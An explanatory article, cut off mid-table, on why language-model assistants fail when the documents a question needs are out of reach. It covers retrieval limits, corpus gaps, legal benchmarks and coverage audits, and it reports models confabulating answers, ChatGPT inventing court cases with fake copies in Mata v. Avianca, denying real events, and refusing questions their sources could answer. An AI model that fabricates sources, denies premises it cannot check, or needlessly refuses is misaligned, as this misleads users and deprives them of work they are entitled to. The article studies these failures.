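# Teaching language models to recognize when the sources a question needs are out of reach

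## What it means for a source to be out of reach

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. The facts in its answers have to come from documents it processed in training or documents that a person or search tool gives it with the question. A source is a document or record that states a fact the answer depends on. It is out of reach when it was not in the training documents and the system cannot fetch it. Court orders that nobody publishes and companies' internal rules are usually out of reach. The model still responds to questions about them, often with a fluent answer that has no factual basis.

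Suppose a legal-aid office for tenants has a language model assistant that can search published housing decisions and the office handbook. A caseworker asks it how the local court treated late repair notices in this year's unreported orders. A repair notice is a tenant's written warning to the landlord that something needs fixing. An unreported order is a ruling that is kept in the court's files but doesn't appear in any law report or public database. The question is clear, and a clerk with the files could answer it in an afternoon, but the assistant can't because its search tool doesn't cover those orders.

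### Model memory and its cut-off

Training adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts its training text well. Model memory is whatever the model can then state without looking anything up. Nobody can list its contents as they could list the files in a folder. Research papers call this memory parametric knowledge. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes it as knowledge that models acquire in training and embed in their weights, and says its weaknesses include being incomplete and out of date.

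A model's training documents stop at some date, called the training cut-off. In late November 2026, the *Models overview* page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave this date as June 2026 for all four of the company's latest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, for a model released on September 1, 2026, lists both a training data cut-off and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", and both are June 2026. The company presumably lists the two separately because people keep writing about a month long after it ends, so the training documents contain relatively little about the last stretch before the cut-off.

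A cut-off date reveals little about which earlier texts the model saw. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), drawn from many datasets with different cut-off dates. The company's web crawler respects paywalls, passwords and CAPTCHAs, so it did not collect court orders that were behind a login. Such an order could still have come from another source. The summary also mentions licensed datasets, chats that users agreed to share, and private datasets from third parties, which it describes only as covering diverse domains. It is therefore sensible to assume that the model did not see a closed record, though an outsider can rarely prove it. The caseworker's orders from January to June almost certainly never reached the open web, and those from July onward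 postdate the June cut-off.

### What a search returns

The usual way to fill gaps in a model's memory is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a fixed collection of documents (the corpus) and gives the model the results along with the question.

The operator first cuts the documents into passages short enough that several fit into one prompt. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) cuts 2,642 pages of a wiki about the video game Minecraft into 11,612 passages. A second model, the embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers (1,536 in Microsoft's documentation examples), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too. The search tool finds the *k* passages whose vectors lie nearest, with *k* chosen by the operator, often five or ten. The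 system then pastes those passages into the prompt, and the language model writes its reply.

Nothing in this procedure checks whether the passages contain the answer. A keyword search can come back empty when a term appears nowhere in the collection. A vector search can't: as Microsoft's *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search* explains, it returns *k* results whenever the index holds at least *k* documents, even for a nonsensical query, because some vectors are always the nearest. The scoring formula has the same property. Microsoft computes the score of a match as

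$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + d}, \qquad d = 1 - \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the question's vector and the passage's. Two vectors pointing the same way score 1. Two pointing in exactly opposite directions have $d = 2$ and still score 0.333, so no passage in the index ever scores zero.

An operator can set a minimum score and drop every result below it, which helps somewhat. Microsoft recommends this only for a single pure vector query, because merging vector and keyword results produces scores in a much narrower and less stable range. Good and bad matches can also have nearly the same score. In Microsoft's sample results for a query about full-text search, the entry for Azure Search scores 0.800 and the one for Azure Media Services scores 0.787.

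The deeper problem is that nearness measures only what a passage is about, so a passage can be near a question without helping to answer it. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a question asking when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another mentions an award the film won. Both are on topic, but his birth year can't be derived from them. Replacing the award passage with one that gives Bong's birth year, 1969, makes the set sufficient, meaning that the passages together contain everything needed to derive the full answer, including the intermediate steps.

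For the caseworker's question, the search might return an appeal decision about a late notice, the handbook page on drafting repair notices and three older disrepair cases. All five passages are relevant, but none is an unreported order from this year. Passages like these may mislead a model more than irrelevant ones would. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compared four collections, and models using a noisy web corpus with all Wikipedia content removed had the second-best accuracy at declining unanswerable questions. Models using live web search gave the best answers but were worse at declining.

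### Four situations that look alike from outside

Suppose the assistant replies that it could not find the orders. Four situations are consistent with that reply. They call for different responses, and some can occur together.

**The source was never in training.** This is harmless on its own, and RAG is designed for this case. The system should search and answer from the passages it finds. A model with no search tool should abstain by saying that it cannot answer from what it can reach, and it should mention its training cut-off if the source's date is the likely reason.

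**The source is not in the corpus.** This is a corpus gap, and rewording the query won't help because there is nothing to find. The model should abstain, say what the collection covers and, if possible, name who holds the missing document. If the source is also missing from the model's training data, the question is a missing-source question, like the caseworker's. The reply should leave open that the document exists. Thakur and colleagues point out that absence from the available sources does not establish that something doesn't exist, since the collection has a cut-off date and new things appear after it.

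**The source is in the corpus but the search did not return it.** This is a retrieval miss. Thakur and colleagues wrote 700 questions whose answers were in their corpus, and their standard search put the target passage among its top five for 91.0% of them. For the other 9.0%, the model received five other passages. In this case the system should search again with different words or a larger *k*, and abstain only if that fails. For example, if a published decision quoted one of this year's orders but used the term "notice of disrepair", a second query might well find it.

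**The source exists, but this user is not allowed to see it.** Office search tools commonly filter results by the user's permissions. Microsoft explains that Azure AI Search compares the user's identity with the permissions stored beside each document and returns only what that user may read. The model never receives the rest, so it cannot distinguish a restricted document from one that does not exist. The stored permissions can also be out of date until the next synchronization, so the assistant may be unable to retrieve files that a caseworker who joined the housing team this morning can open by hand. The model should protect the restricted content and direct the user to whoever grants access.

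The operator decides whether to reveal that a restricted document exists. The HTTP standard gives servers the same choice. A server may answer with a 403 ("Forbidden"), or it may hide the item with a 404 ("Not Found"), which means that the server either didn't find the item or won't disclose that it exists. An assistant can similarly say "I can't answer this from the documents available to you", which is true whether or not a restricted document exists.

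Observers easily confuse these situations, and benchmark scores can hide the difference. Part of *MemArena* (2026) tests whether assistants that store a person's history withhold that person's protected facts from people who should not get them. The systems often did, but mostly because they did not have the facts available. In the one system whose searches the researchers could audit session by session, the relevant session fell outside the top ten results for 76.7% of 73 such questions. Better search could well have led to leaks.

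### The possible responses

The table gives the six kinds of response and what each would look like from the legal-aid assistant.

| Response | Definition | The legal-aid assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Supported answer | The passages contain everything the answer states | Once the office has obtained the orders and added them to the corpus: "In two of this year's three orders the judge excused the late notice. In the third the judge dismissed the claim." |
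| Abstention | The reply states that the system cannot give the answer from what it can reach | "I can search published decisions and the handbook. This year's unreported orders are in neither, so I can't tell you how the court treated late notices in them. The court office may be able to supply copies." |
| Confabulation | A plausible, specific answer that no available source supports | "This year the court has excused notices up to 14 days late." |
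| Premise denial | The reply asserts that the thing does not exist, when the system only failed to find it | "The court has made no unreported orders on late repair notices this year." |
| Answer from memory | An answer from model memory that the corpus does not support | "Courts usually excuse a late notice if the landlord already knew about the defect." |
| False refusal | An abstention although the needed source was available | The abstention above, word for word, after the office has added the orders |

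The wording of an abstention does not show whether it is correct, because that depends on which sources were in reach. After a retrieval miss, it also depends on whether one is judging the model or the whole system. The model was right to abstain given the passages it received, but the system as a whole declined a question it had the material to answer.

Premise denial is easy to mistake for caution, and it may be the worst type of reply for the caseworker because it gives her a reason to stop looking. It also happens outside the laboratory. Hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, ChatGPT's reply to a question about the capture began "That didn't happen", according to a Wired test described by the Columbia Journalism Review. Thakur and colleagues saw models deny the existence of items newly added to the game. They count such a denial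 as an error even when it is true, because the model had no grounds for it. Some replies mix the types. The researchers' automatic grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of labels, and the disagreements mainly involved replies that began with an abstention and went on to a denial.

An answer from memory may be correct. The rule in the table, for example, could be sound general law, but it doesn't report what this court did this year, and a reader cannot tell from the text whether the model learned the rule or made it up. Even when the prompt includes passages, the reader can't be sure the answer comes from them. Augenstein notes that models often ignore supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

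Confabulation and false refusal tend to trade off against each other. Chen and colleagues told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" whenever the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages, and they refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient ones. SmolLM2-135M, the smallest, answered nearly everything. Qwen3-14B answered only 40.7% of the unsupported questions but also refused 27.0% of the supported ones. All 12 models are small by current standards, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a flagship model of late 2026. Developers do want flagship models to decline when they lack an answer. Anthropic (2026) treats guessing instead of saying "I don't know" as a lapse of honesty, though common ways of scoring models reward the guess.

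### Why more reasoning does not help

A missing-source question differs from a hard question and from an ambiguous one. Suppose the handbook sets a 14-day deadline for repair notices and explains how to count public holidays, and the caseworker asks whether a notice posted on December 23 was late. Answering takes some care, but the assistant has every fact it needs, and a stronger model or a longer chain of reasoning will more often get it right. If the question is ambiguous because "late notice" might mean the tenant's repair notice or the landlord's notice of a repair visit, the assistant can ask which one the caseworker means.

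A model cannot work out what a judge wrote in an unreported order from the published decisions, however long it reasons about them. It can predict what the judge probably wrote, and the prediction may be useful to the caseworker if the reply labels it as one. But the caseworker asked how the court treated late notices, not how it would likely treat them. Thakur and colleagues made the same distinction. They kept questions that a player could guess by assuming an old rule carries over to a new item, but they counted only abstention as correct, reasoning that even a correct answer would be a guess.

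Chen and colleagues argue that whether the passages contain the answer depends only on the question and the passages, not on which model reads them. This is slightly too strong, since any reader needs some background knowledge to derive anything from a passage, but no amount of background knowledge includes the text of an order its author never published.

Extra reasoning can even make models worse at abstaining. Thakur and colleagues tested 13 models without retrieval, with step-by-step thinking on and off. Thinking significantly lowered the share of correct abstentions for eight models and raised it for none. When models stopped abstaining, they most often denied the question's premise instead. With retrieved passages in the prompt, the effect varied by model.

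## Missing sources in law, internal rules and private records

Reasoning cannot supply the text of a missing document, so whoever builds an assistant should find out which documents it lacks before users start asking about them. The easiest way is to survey the domain, starting with users' questions. The builder collects a few dozen real questions and writes beside each one which document a competent person would open to answer it, who holds that document, and what prevents the assistant from reading it. For the legal-aid office, part of the list might look like this:

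| Kind of source | Who holds it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Housing statutes | Government websites | Open |
| Office handbook | The office | In the corpus |
| Published appeal decisions | Courts and free databases | Mostly open |
| Judgments in subscription databases | Commercial publishers | Closed until the office pays, and perhaps afterwards if the license forbids machine use |
| This year's unreported orders | The local court's files | Closed, but the court may supply copies |
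| Rulings a judge gave orally | Perhaps nobody, until someone orders a transcript | Closed |
| Sealed case files | The court | Closed to everyone except the people the court admits |
| Repair logs | The landlord | Closed, unless the landlord hands them over in a dispute |

The status column needs this much detail because what a user can do depends on why the source is unavailable. A user can pay for a paywalled judgment and may be able to get an unreported order by writing to request it, but when a file is sealed, the assistant can only explain that it has no access.

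### How much case law is closed

American lawyers use "unreported" and "unpublished" in a different sense from the caseworker's. Kagan, Gill and Marouf (2018), in *Invisible Adjudication*, call them antiquated terms for decisions that do not set a precedent. Judges leave these decisions out of the official volumes, but lawyers can often find them in Westlaw or Lexis, the two big subscription databases. In the year to September 30, 2025, 85.9% of federal appeals courts' opinions and orders were unpublished, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*. The share ranged from 61.9% in the First Circuit, which covers part of New England, to 92.2% in the Ninth, on the west coast.

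A builder who read that figure as the share out of reach would overstate the gap about threefold. *Missing Decisions* (McAlister, 2021) compared the courts' own totals with what the databases held. Of roughly 34,000 appellate decisions in one twelve-month period, about 27% were missing from Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law. In some years the share reached 40%. The gap comes mostly from how judges label their rulings. The databases collect what the courts post free of charge, which includes rulings labeled "opinion". Rulings labeled "judgment" may be available only through PACER, the federal courts' electronic filing system, which charges fees that the databases do not routinely pay.

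*Jones v. Gelb* is one of the missing rulings. In 2017 the First Circuit let a prisoner's claim go forward against an officer accused of pepper-spraying him while he sat in full restraints. According to McAlister, the ruling arguably made new law in that circuit. An assistant that searched any of the three databases for such a ruling would not find it, and could easily report that none existed. Asking the vendor might not have helped, because a Westlaw attorney had written in an email that probably only sealed appellate decisions were missing.

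Rantanen objects in *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals* that the 27% estimate rests on summary tables and leaves out the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles patents. The period the estimate covers is also about nine years old. A more important problem for an assistant is that the missing decisions seem to disproportionately involve people without lawyers, criminal defendants and noncitizens, so a summary of "how the courts usually rule" based on the visible decisions would be skewed. Other rulings are sealed, which makes them hard to count as well as read. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, mentions that Kagan and colleagues encountered some among immigration appeals.

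In England and Wales the obstacle is more often a paywall. *How public is public law?* (Hoadley, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2022) examined 5,408 judicial review judgments from 2015 to 2020, which decide whether a public body acted lawfully. Only about 55% were free to read on the charity-run database BAILII, and the rest required a subscription. Judges had generally given the paywalled ones orally, straight after the argument, in simpler cases. A free official database, Find Case Law, opened in April 2022, and ICLR's *Publication of listed judgments* (2023) reviewed its first year. The Law Gazette reported that about 20% of the judgments one might expect there were missing. Publication varied sharply by court. The civil side of the Court of Appeal left only 3% of its judgments unpublished. The Family Division posted just 26% of its judgments on the day, perhaps because it has to check that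 they don't identify the parties.

Germany publishes far less. Bitkom's *Open Data in der Justiz* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's association, reports that public databases held about 3.5% of civil and administrative court decisions from 2023 and 2024. The figure for civil cases in the regional courts was 1.3%. Bitkom wants more open data and has a commercial interest in it, but the numbers come from SWR Data Lab, a public broadcaster's data team, and the country's freedom-of-information commissioners use the same analysis. Their working group's report, Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit's *Veröffentlichung von Gerichtsentscheidungen* (2026), gives 8.2% for the higher regional courts and 67.3% for the higher administrative courts. The top federal courts publish every decision that comes with reasons. The analysis did not cover the local courts, where disputes between German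 tenants and landlords normally start.

According to the commissioners' report, the database of one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, holds 210,406 decisions. Even a collection that large can contain only a small fraction of what the courts decided. The same report describes states where courts publish a decision mainly when somebody asks for it, which requires knowing that it exists. Sometimes nobody knows how many decisions there were in total.

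The figures from the three countries can't be ranked against each other because each study counted something different. McAlister counted appeals that courts had decided on their merits, Hoadley and colleagues counted judgments that a commercial publisher already had, and SWR Data Lab compared its count of rulings at several court levels with court statistics. A builder needs the figure for the court and level that users ask about, because figures within a single country can range from about 1% to nearly 100%.

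### Internal rules and private records

The public rarely knows how many internal rules exist, since often only the body that wrote them has a list. Tax work is a typical case. In *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence*, Shanivendra (2026) lists policy manuals and audit memoranda among the documents that tax authorities rely on. The paper's system searches 298 public documents from the US Internal Revenue Service and the tax authorities of California and New York. Using only public documents was a sound choice for privacy. But if an analyst asks how large a discrepancy has to be before auditors reopen an earlier year, the answer may be in an internal memorandum, and the search will return only published guidance on discrepancies. The survey should list the memorandum as closed even though the collection holds plenty on the same subject.

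Some rules are public by law, but a crawler can't find them because they are announced only on paper. According to Bitkom, German towns announce their bylaws in digital or printed gazettes, or in another form customary locally.

Company and patient records take less research because the builder should treat them all as closed unless the holder has connected them to the system. Published knowledge can't replace these records. A pharmacology textbook gives the usual dose of a drug, but only the patient's chart shows the dose they took in March. The holder may also be unable to connect the records. Many law firms cannot send client material to outside services, as Demir notes in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), so a model on someone else's servers will never have access to it.

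### Invented citations in court

A lawyer who asks a model for legal authority it can't reach may end up citing cases that don't exist. The New York case *Mata v. Avianca* made this problem famous in 2023. Counsel used ChatGPT to oppose a motion to dismiss. They said their limited research subscription made it hard to access the relevant federal decisions. ChatGPT invented at least six cases, then supplied fake copies when the court asked counsel for the decisions. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

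Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 on November 23, 2026. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

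New cases have fallen through 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and Charlotin credits better models and tools. Part of the drop may be due to reporting delays, because the database relies on people reporting cases and the latest quarters are probably incomplete. Demir, however, cites a finding that the rate of invented citations did not consistently decline across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. Both accounts may be right, since GPT-5.1 is now several versions old.

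It is unknown how many of these matters began with a missing source. In an October snapshot of 2,203 matters, 933 involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. In those, the source existed and somebody misread it or never read it. Subtracting them doesn't give the number of missing-source cases, because a single filing can both misuse a real authority and cite an invented one, as the one in *Mata* did. An invented case may stand in for a real decision that the model couldn't reach, or there may be no such decision because no court ever ruled the way the lawyer wanted.

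An opinion piece in National Magazine (2026) reports 249 fictitious citations in 138 Canadian decisions from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. In 102 of those decisions, the court found or presumed that AI had made up the citations. The piece also notes that most public AI tools do not search a legal database when asked for case law. These tools have no decisions to consult, so they answer from memory or invent an answer.

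Checking citations against a database catches invented ones. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that Hicks writes for, matches citations against more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. It would also flag a real decision that the collection lacks, so a "not found" result should prompt a search of the court's own docket before anyone accuses a colleague of fabrication. This matters most in state courts, which hear the vast majority of American cases. Hicks says tests of legal AI mostly cover the federal courts, whose filings PACER gathers in one place.

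Tools that search a legal database also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an audit by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The audit appeared in a journal in 2025 and tested products older than that, so the range can't be assumed to apply to tools on sale today. The range is also a share of all queries and combines errors involving missing sources with misreadings of documents the tool had retrieved, so it gives no separate rate for missing sources.

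### A legal test with the right answer removed

Demir isolated the missing-source part in October 2026 with a modified version of CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test built from US court opinions. American judges often follow a case citation with a short parenthesis stating the case's holding, the point of law it decided. CaseHOLD blanks out that parenthesis and offers five candidates. One is what the judge wrote, and the other four are similarly worded holdings from other citations. The test set has 5,314 items.

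The modified version adds a sixth option to every item, stating that none of the listed holdings is correct. In 1,670 randomly chosen items (31% of the total), Demir also replaced the correct holding with the most similarly worded holding from elsewhere in the test set, excluding near-copies, so that the sixth option became the right answer. The replacements did not stand out, because they were about as close in wording to the true holding as CaseHOLD's ordinary wrong options are. In one item, the court declined to create a remedy for the appellant, and the replacement was a holding about a remedy that the party had not sought in time. All six generative models in the study chose that replacement.

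The other four models were decision models, a type that the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026 with a model called Jev. A decision model is built on a language model but writes no text. It takes a passage and a closed list of options and returns a probability for each. These probabilities are meant to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% are right.

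| Model | Type | Correct on the original test | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right one was listed | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | $0.035 |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | $0.021 |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | $0.012 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | $0.058 |
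| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | $0.659 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% | $0.065 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% | $0.234 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | $0.077 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | $0.066 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% | $0.084 |

How well a model finds the right holding is a poor predictor of how well it notices that the right holding is missing. Claude Haiku and GLM score within a point of each other on the original test, but when none of the holdings is right, Haiku still picks one in 81% of items and GLM in 62%. Asking a model how confident it is does not reliably catch these errors either. In a pilot, GPT-6 Luna failed to abstain on 60% of the items where no holding was right, yet it reported 91% confidence on average in those wrong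 choices.

Jev appears to be the most cautious model, but it declines about one in four questions it could have answered. It is also worse than two of the other decision models at distinguishing items that have a correct holding from items that don't. The usual measure of this is AUROC, which here is the chance that a random item without a correct holding gets a higher probability of "none" than a random item with one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Jev scores 0.784 and pplx-decider 0.887.

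In the table, pplx-decider looks too unwilling to abstain because of its default cutoff, which a user can change by setting a threshold on the probability of "none". If its false abstentions rise from 1.8% to 4.2%, the share of missing holdings it recognizes rises from 43.5% to 57.7%. Gemini, the best generative model, recognizes 62.2% with the same rate of false abstentions. It still beat every decision model at that rate, but at roughly 55 times pplx-decider's price on the original test. Gemini also returns only its choice, without a probability on which a user could set a threshold.

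### Pairing two models and counting the cost

A decision model is cheap enough to check every answer, and Demir tried three ways of using one. Under the veto policy, the system accepts the generative model's answer unless the decision model's probability of "none" exceeds a threshold. Under the agreement gate, which needs no threshold, the system accepts an answer only if both models choose the same option and sends everything else to a person. The third policy saves money by using the decision model's answer whenever that model is confident and calling the generative model only for the rest. For policies that needed a threshold, Demir chose it on 30% of the items and reported results on the other 70% (3,720 items).

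On those items, Gemini alone cited a wrong holding 18.4% of the time and sent 3.0% to a person for review even though the right holding was on the list. Gating it with pplx-decider cut wrong citations to 9.4% but raised these needless reviews to 12.7%. The share of correct outcomes barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.0%.

Accuracy alone would therefore make the gate look slightly harmful. The comparison changes once a wrong citation costs more than a needless review, which is the idea behind penalty scoring in general. Let $k$ be the cost of a wrong citation measured in needless reviews. The cost per 100 items is then

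$$\text{Gemini alone: } 18.4k + 3.0 \qquad \text{gated: } 9.4k + 12.7$$

The two totals are equal when $9.0k = 9.7$, or $k \approx 1.08$, so the gate is worth using when a wrong citation does more harm than about 1.1 needless reviews. If a review takes ten minutes, that threshold is about eleven minutes of somebody's time, and a fine like the one in *Mata* is a much larger loss. At $k = 5$, the total is 95.0 without the gate and 59.7 with it.

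The gate can beat Gemini alone and still not be the best choice. At $k = 10$, the cheapest policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of all items to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less. With that much human review, an office might reasonably question how much the model saves it. Demir acknowledges that nobody has measured $k$ for legal research, and it surely differs between a tenant's first letter and an appeal brief.

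The study's accounting makes the gate look better in two ways. It counts a flag on an item with no correct holding as a correct outcome, so the lawyer has to review more than 12.7% of items. The experimenter also chose the 31% share of missing holdings. If the right authority were absent less often, the gate would have fewer wrong citations to stop and more good answers to hold back, and the break-even point would probably rise.

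The 18.4% also includes errors not caused by missing sources. The results on the full test set imply that Gemini picked a holding when none was right in about 12 of every 100 items. In nearly 7 more, the right holding was on the list and Gemini chose another. Roughly a third of its wrong citations were therefore ordinary mistakes.

### A copy that runs on the office's own computer

A firm that can't send client files to an outside service can't use Jev either, since it runs on TypeSafe's servers. Demir tested a way round this called distillation, which trains a small model to copy a larger one's outputs. The student was Qwen3-8B, a model whose weights anyone can download. For each of 10,000 training items Jev gave its probabilities $p_i$ for the options, and training adjusted Qwen3-8B so that its own probabilities $q_i$ made this quantity small:

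$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The student was trained only on Jev's judgments, without the correct answers. Training took about 90 minutes on one workstation graphics card.

The copy scored 63.8% on the modified test, almost the same as Jev's 63.9%. It picked a holding in 31.2% of the items without a correct one and wrongly abstained in 24.6% of the rest. Its probabilities were better calibrated than Jev's, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 2.5 points against 5.6. A second copy of Qwen3-8B, trained on the correct answers instead of Jev's outputs, scored 74.9% and wrongly abstained only 7.2% of the time. But it picked a holding in 38.1% of the items without a correct one, so an office with labeled data still has to decide which error matters more.

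The untrained Qwen3-8B picked a holding in 21.8% of the items where none was right, the lowest rate in the study. The rate was low because the model answered "none" to most questions, whether or not one of the holdings was right, so this column can mislead when read alone.

These results come from one training run per version, and a student inherits its teacher's mistakes. The method is appealing because a firm could collect the teacher's probabilities on published opinions and then run the student on its private files. The firm would need to test the student on those files first, because the experiment doesn't show that caution learned from court opinions carries over to contracts or client letters.

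### What a constructed absence leaves out

Demir removed the right holding from the list of options, but a model may still be able to recall it. CaseHOLD draws on public opinions from before 2021, and the models have memorized many of them. Given only the citation of the cited case, Gemini picked the correct holding from the original five options 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Replacing every case name and citation with a fictitious one lowered the models' scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so they do not depend on this memory. But a model that has memorized the true holding can use it to detect that the holding is missing from the list. Models have no such memory of the caseworker's orders, and may well do worse there than on the modified CaseHOLD.

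The test also makes abstaining easy by listing it as an option. An assistant that writes free text has to raise the possibility itself, then word the refusal so that the lawyer can act on it. Demir lists some other ways authority can be missing: a later court has overruled the case, it comes from the wrong jurisdiction, or it never existed. The generative models ran with little or no reasoning and on a single prompt, and even the most expensive cost 66 cents per thousand questions, so the rates are better evidence about cheap models doing bulk checks than about the strongest models.

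Sources can be missing more naturally in statutes, because one law often leaves a detail to another. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from South Korean fire-safety rules, where an act leaves details to decrees and the decrees leave them to technical standards. One rule calls a floor "windowless" if its openings add up to no more than a thirtieth of the floor area, but finding out how to measure floor area requires following a reference to a decree under the Building Act. The researchers had a model write questions on pairs of linked documents. They discarded 1,076 questions that could be answered from the first document alone and kept 3,395.

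With both documents in the prompt, five models answered 79% to 86% of the questions correctly. The researchers then withheld the second document and told the models to choose "cannot be determined" if the evidence was insufficient. The models did so on 43% to 72% of the questions, with GPT-4o scoring highest and the smaller open-weight models staying below 55%. On the other questions, the models gave answers that the first document did not support.

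This test controls what is in the corpus but not what the models remember from training. With no documents, the same models got 56% to 67% right, far above chance, so some of the unsupported answers were probably correct answers from memory. The researchers still count them as failures, which is reasonable for rules that change. South Korea, for example, split its fire code in two in 2022, and models with older training data tend to give the standard that no longer applies. Withholding a document also resembles a failed search as much as a gap in the corpus. On real questions from the public, even the best search method, which followed the references between laws, returned only about 55% of the needed documents in its top ten results.

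Chae and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models further training on legal text. Both got better at answering with the full documents and with none, but worse at recognizing that the second document was missing. An office that trains a model on housing law should repeat the withheld-document test afterwards, since scores on ordinary questions can rise even as this ability declines.

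## Estimating how much of the needed material a collection holds

A survey lists the kinds of document an assistant lacks but doesn't show how often users will need them. The builder can measure this frequency before choosing or tuning a model, because it depends only on users' questions and the documents in the corpus.

Question coverage is the share of real questions that the corpus could answer if the search always returned the right passages. It is easy to confuse with recall, which is the share of relevant documents in the corpus that the search returns. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), about the tools lawyers use to find evidence in electronic files, stresses that recall refers to the entire collection and the overall search effort, whatever technology is involved. A better search can fix low recall, but low coverage requires more documents, because an assistant with perfect recall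 can still fail on half its questions if the corpus lacks the answers.

### Labeling a sample of questions

In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) measured question coverage for an assistant that runs on an Android device and answers clinical questions from nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Its corpus is 87 guideline documents split into 63,650 passages. Comparing every passage with every question was impractical, so Ren pooled the top 20 passages that each of seven search tools returned for a question, and a language model graded them from 0 to 6. A question counted as covered if any passage in the pool reached a set grade.

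The corpus covered 96.5% of the questions at a lenient threshold of 3, meaning some useful content, and 89.4% at a strict threshold of 5, meaning complete and specific content. Ren concludes that only adding documents can help with the rest, which is 3.5% of the questions at the lenient threshold and 10.6% at the strict one.

The pool of passages has to be wide, because a narrow one makes a corpus seem to hold less relevant material than it does. In *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, Ren (2026) first pooled the top ten passages from three search tools for a companion benchmark over the same corpus. A wider search on 100 sample queries showed that the first pool had caught only about half of the known relevant passages. A narrow pool lowers measured question coverage less than recall, because one good passage is enough to cover a question.

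Neither bar corresponds exactly to having sufficient passages. The grade is

$$\text{topic} \times (\text{content} + \text{guidance} + \text{density}),$$

where topic is 0 or 1 and the other three run from 0 to 2. One of Ren's examples asks which signs and laboratory findings indicate severe pre-eclampsia and HELLP syndrome, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A passage that defines the syndrome but gives no diagnostic thresholds scores 1 × (2 + 0 + 2) = 4. It clears the lenient bar without answering the question. A passage with an exact dose buried in a long page also scores 4, because its density is 0, so it fails the strict bar even though the answer is there.

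The grader is another source of error. In a check on 62 query-passage pairs, its grades matched a stronger model's on 59 at the lenient bar and 53 at the strict one. The nine strict disagreements are 15% of the pairs, more than the 10.6% of questions counted as uncovered in the audit. No clinicians took part in this check. Grading errors probably inflate coverage, since one overly generous grade among as many as 140 passages is enough to count a question as covered.

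The 312 questions were also cases written by nurses in Kenya rather than Zanzibar, because a planned field test could not go ahead. Even if they represent Zanzibar well, sampling error alone means the share of questions with no useful passage could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%.

A builder without a question log can have a model write questions from the corpus. These questions can measure the search but not coverage, because each one has its answer in the corpus by construction. Ren's benchmark has 3,185 such queries. The assistant's search put a complete, specific passage in its top three for 70.4% of them, and the remaining 29.6% are retrieval misses.

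Coverage can look much lower in a log of real questions than it did in the Kenyan cases. Gupta, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), in *What Students Actually Ask*, analyzed 4,093 questions from participants in an online internship program that the researchers help run. People had resolved 2,664 of them without linking to an entry in the program's FAQ. Only 8.0% of those 2,664 closely matched a question that an existing entry had already resolved. The comparison relied on shared words and so missed paraphrases, but a much looser threshold raised the figure only to 13.3%.

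At least 20.4% of the questions were about the progress of a participant's own submission. No stored answer can include that information, so writing more entries would not help. The assistant needs access to the live record, or it should direct the participant to someone who has access.

For the legal-aid office, a reasonable audit would draw 300 questions at random from the log and, for each one, pool results from a keyword search and several vector searches. A caseworker would then mark whether the pooled passages together contain the answer. This label records whether the collection as a whole can answer the question. The running system would separately check whether the passages retrieved for a particular reply are sufficient.

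### Topics and question types missing from the sample

An average over a sample can hide a topic that the sample skipped. Suppose the office's audit happens to include no eviction questions:

| Topic | Share of real questions | Share of the sample | Share the corpus can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 50% | 62.5% | 95% |
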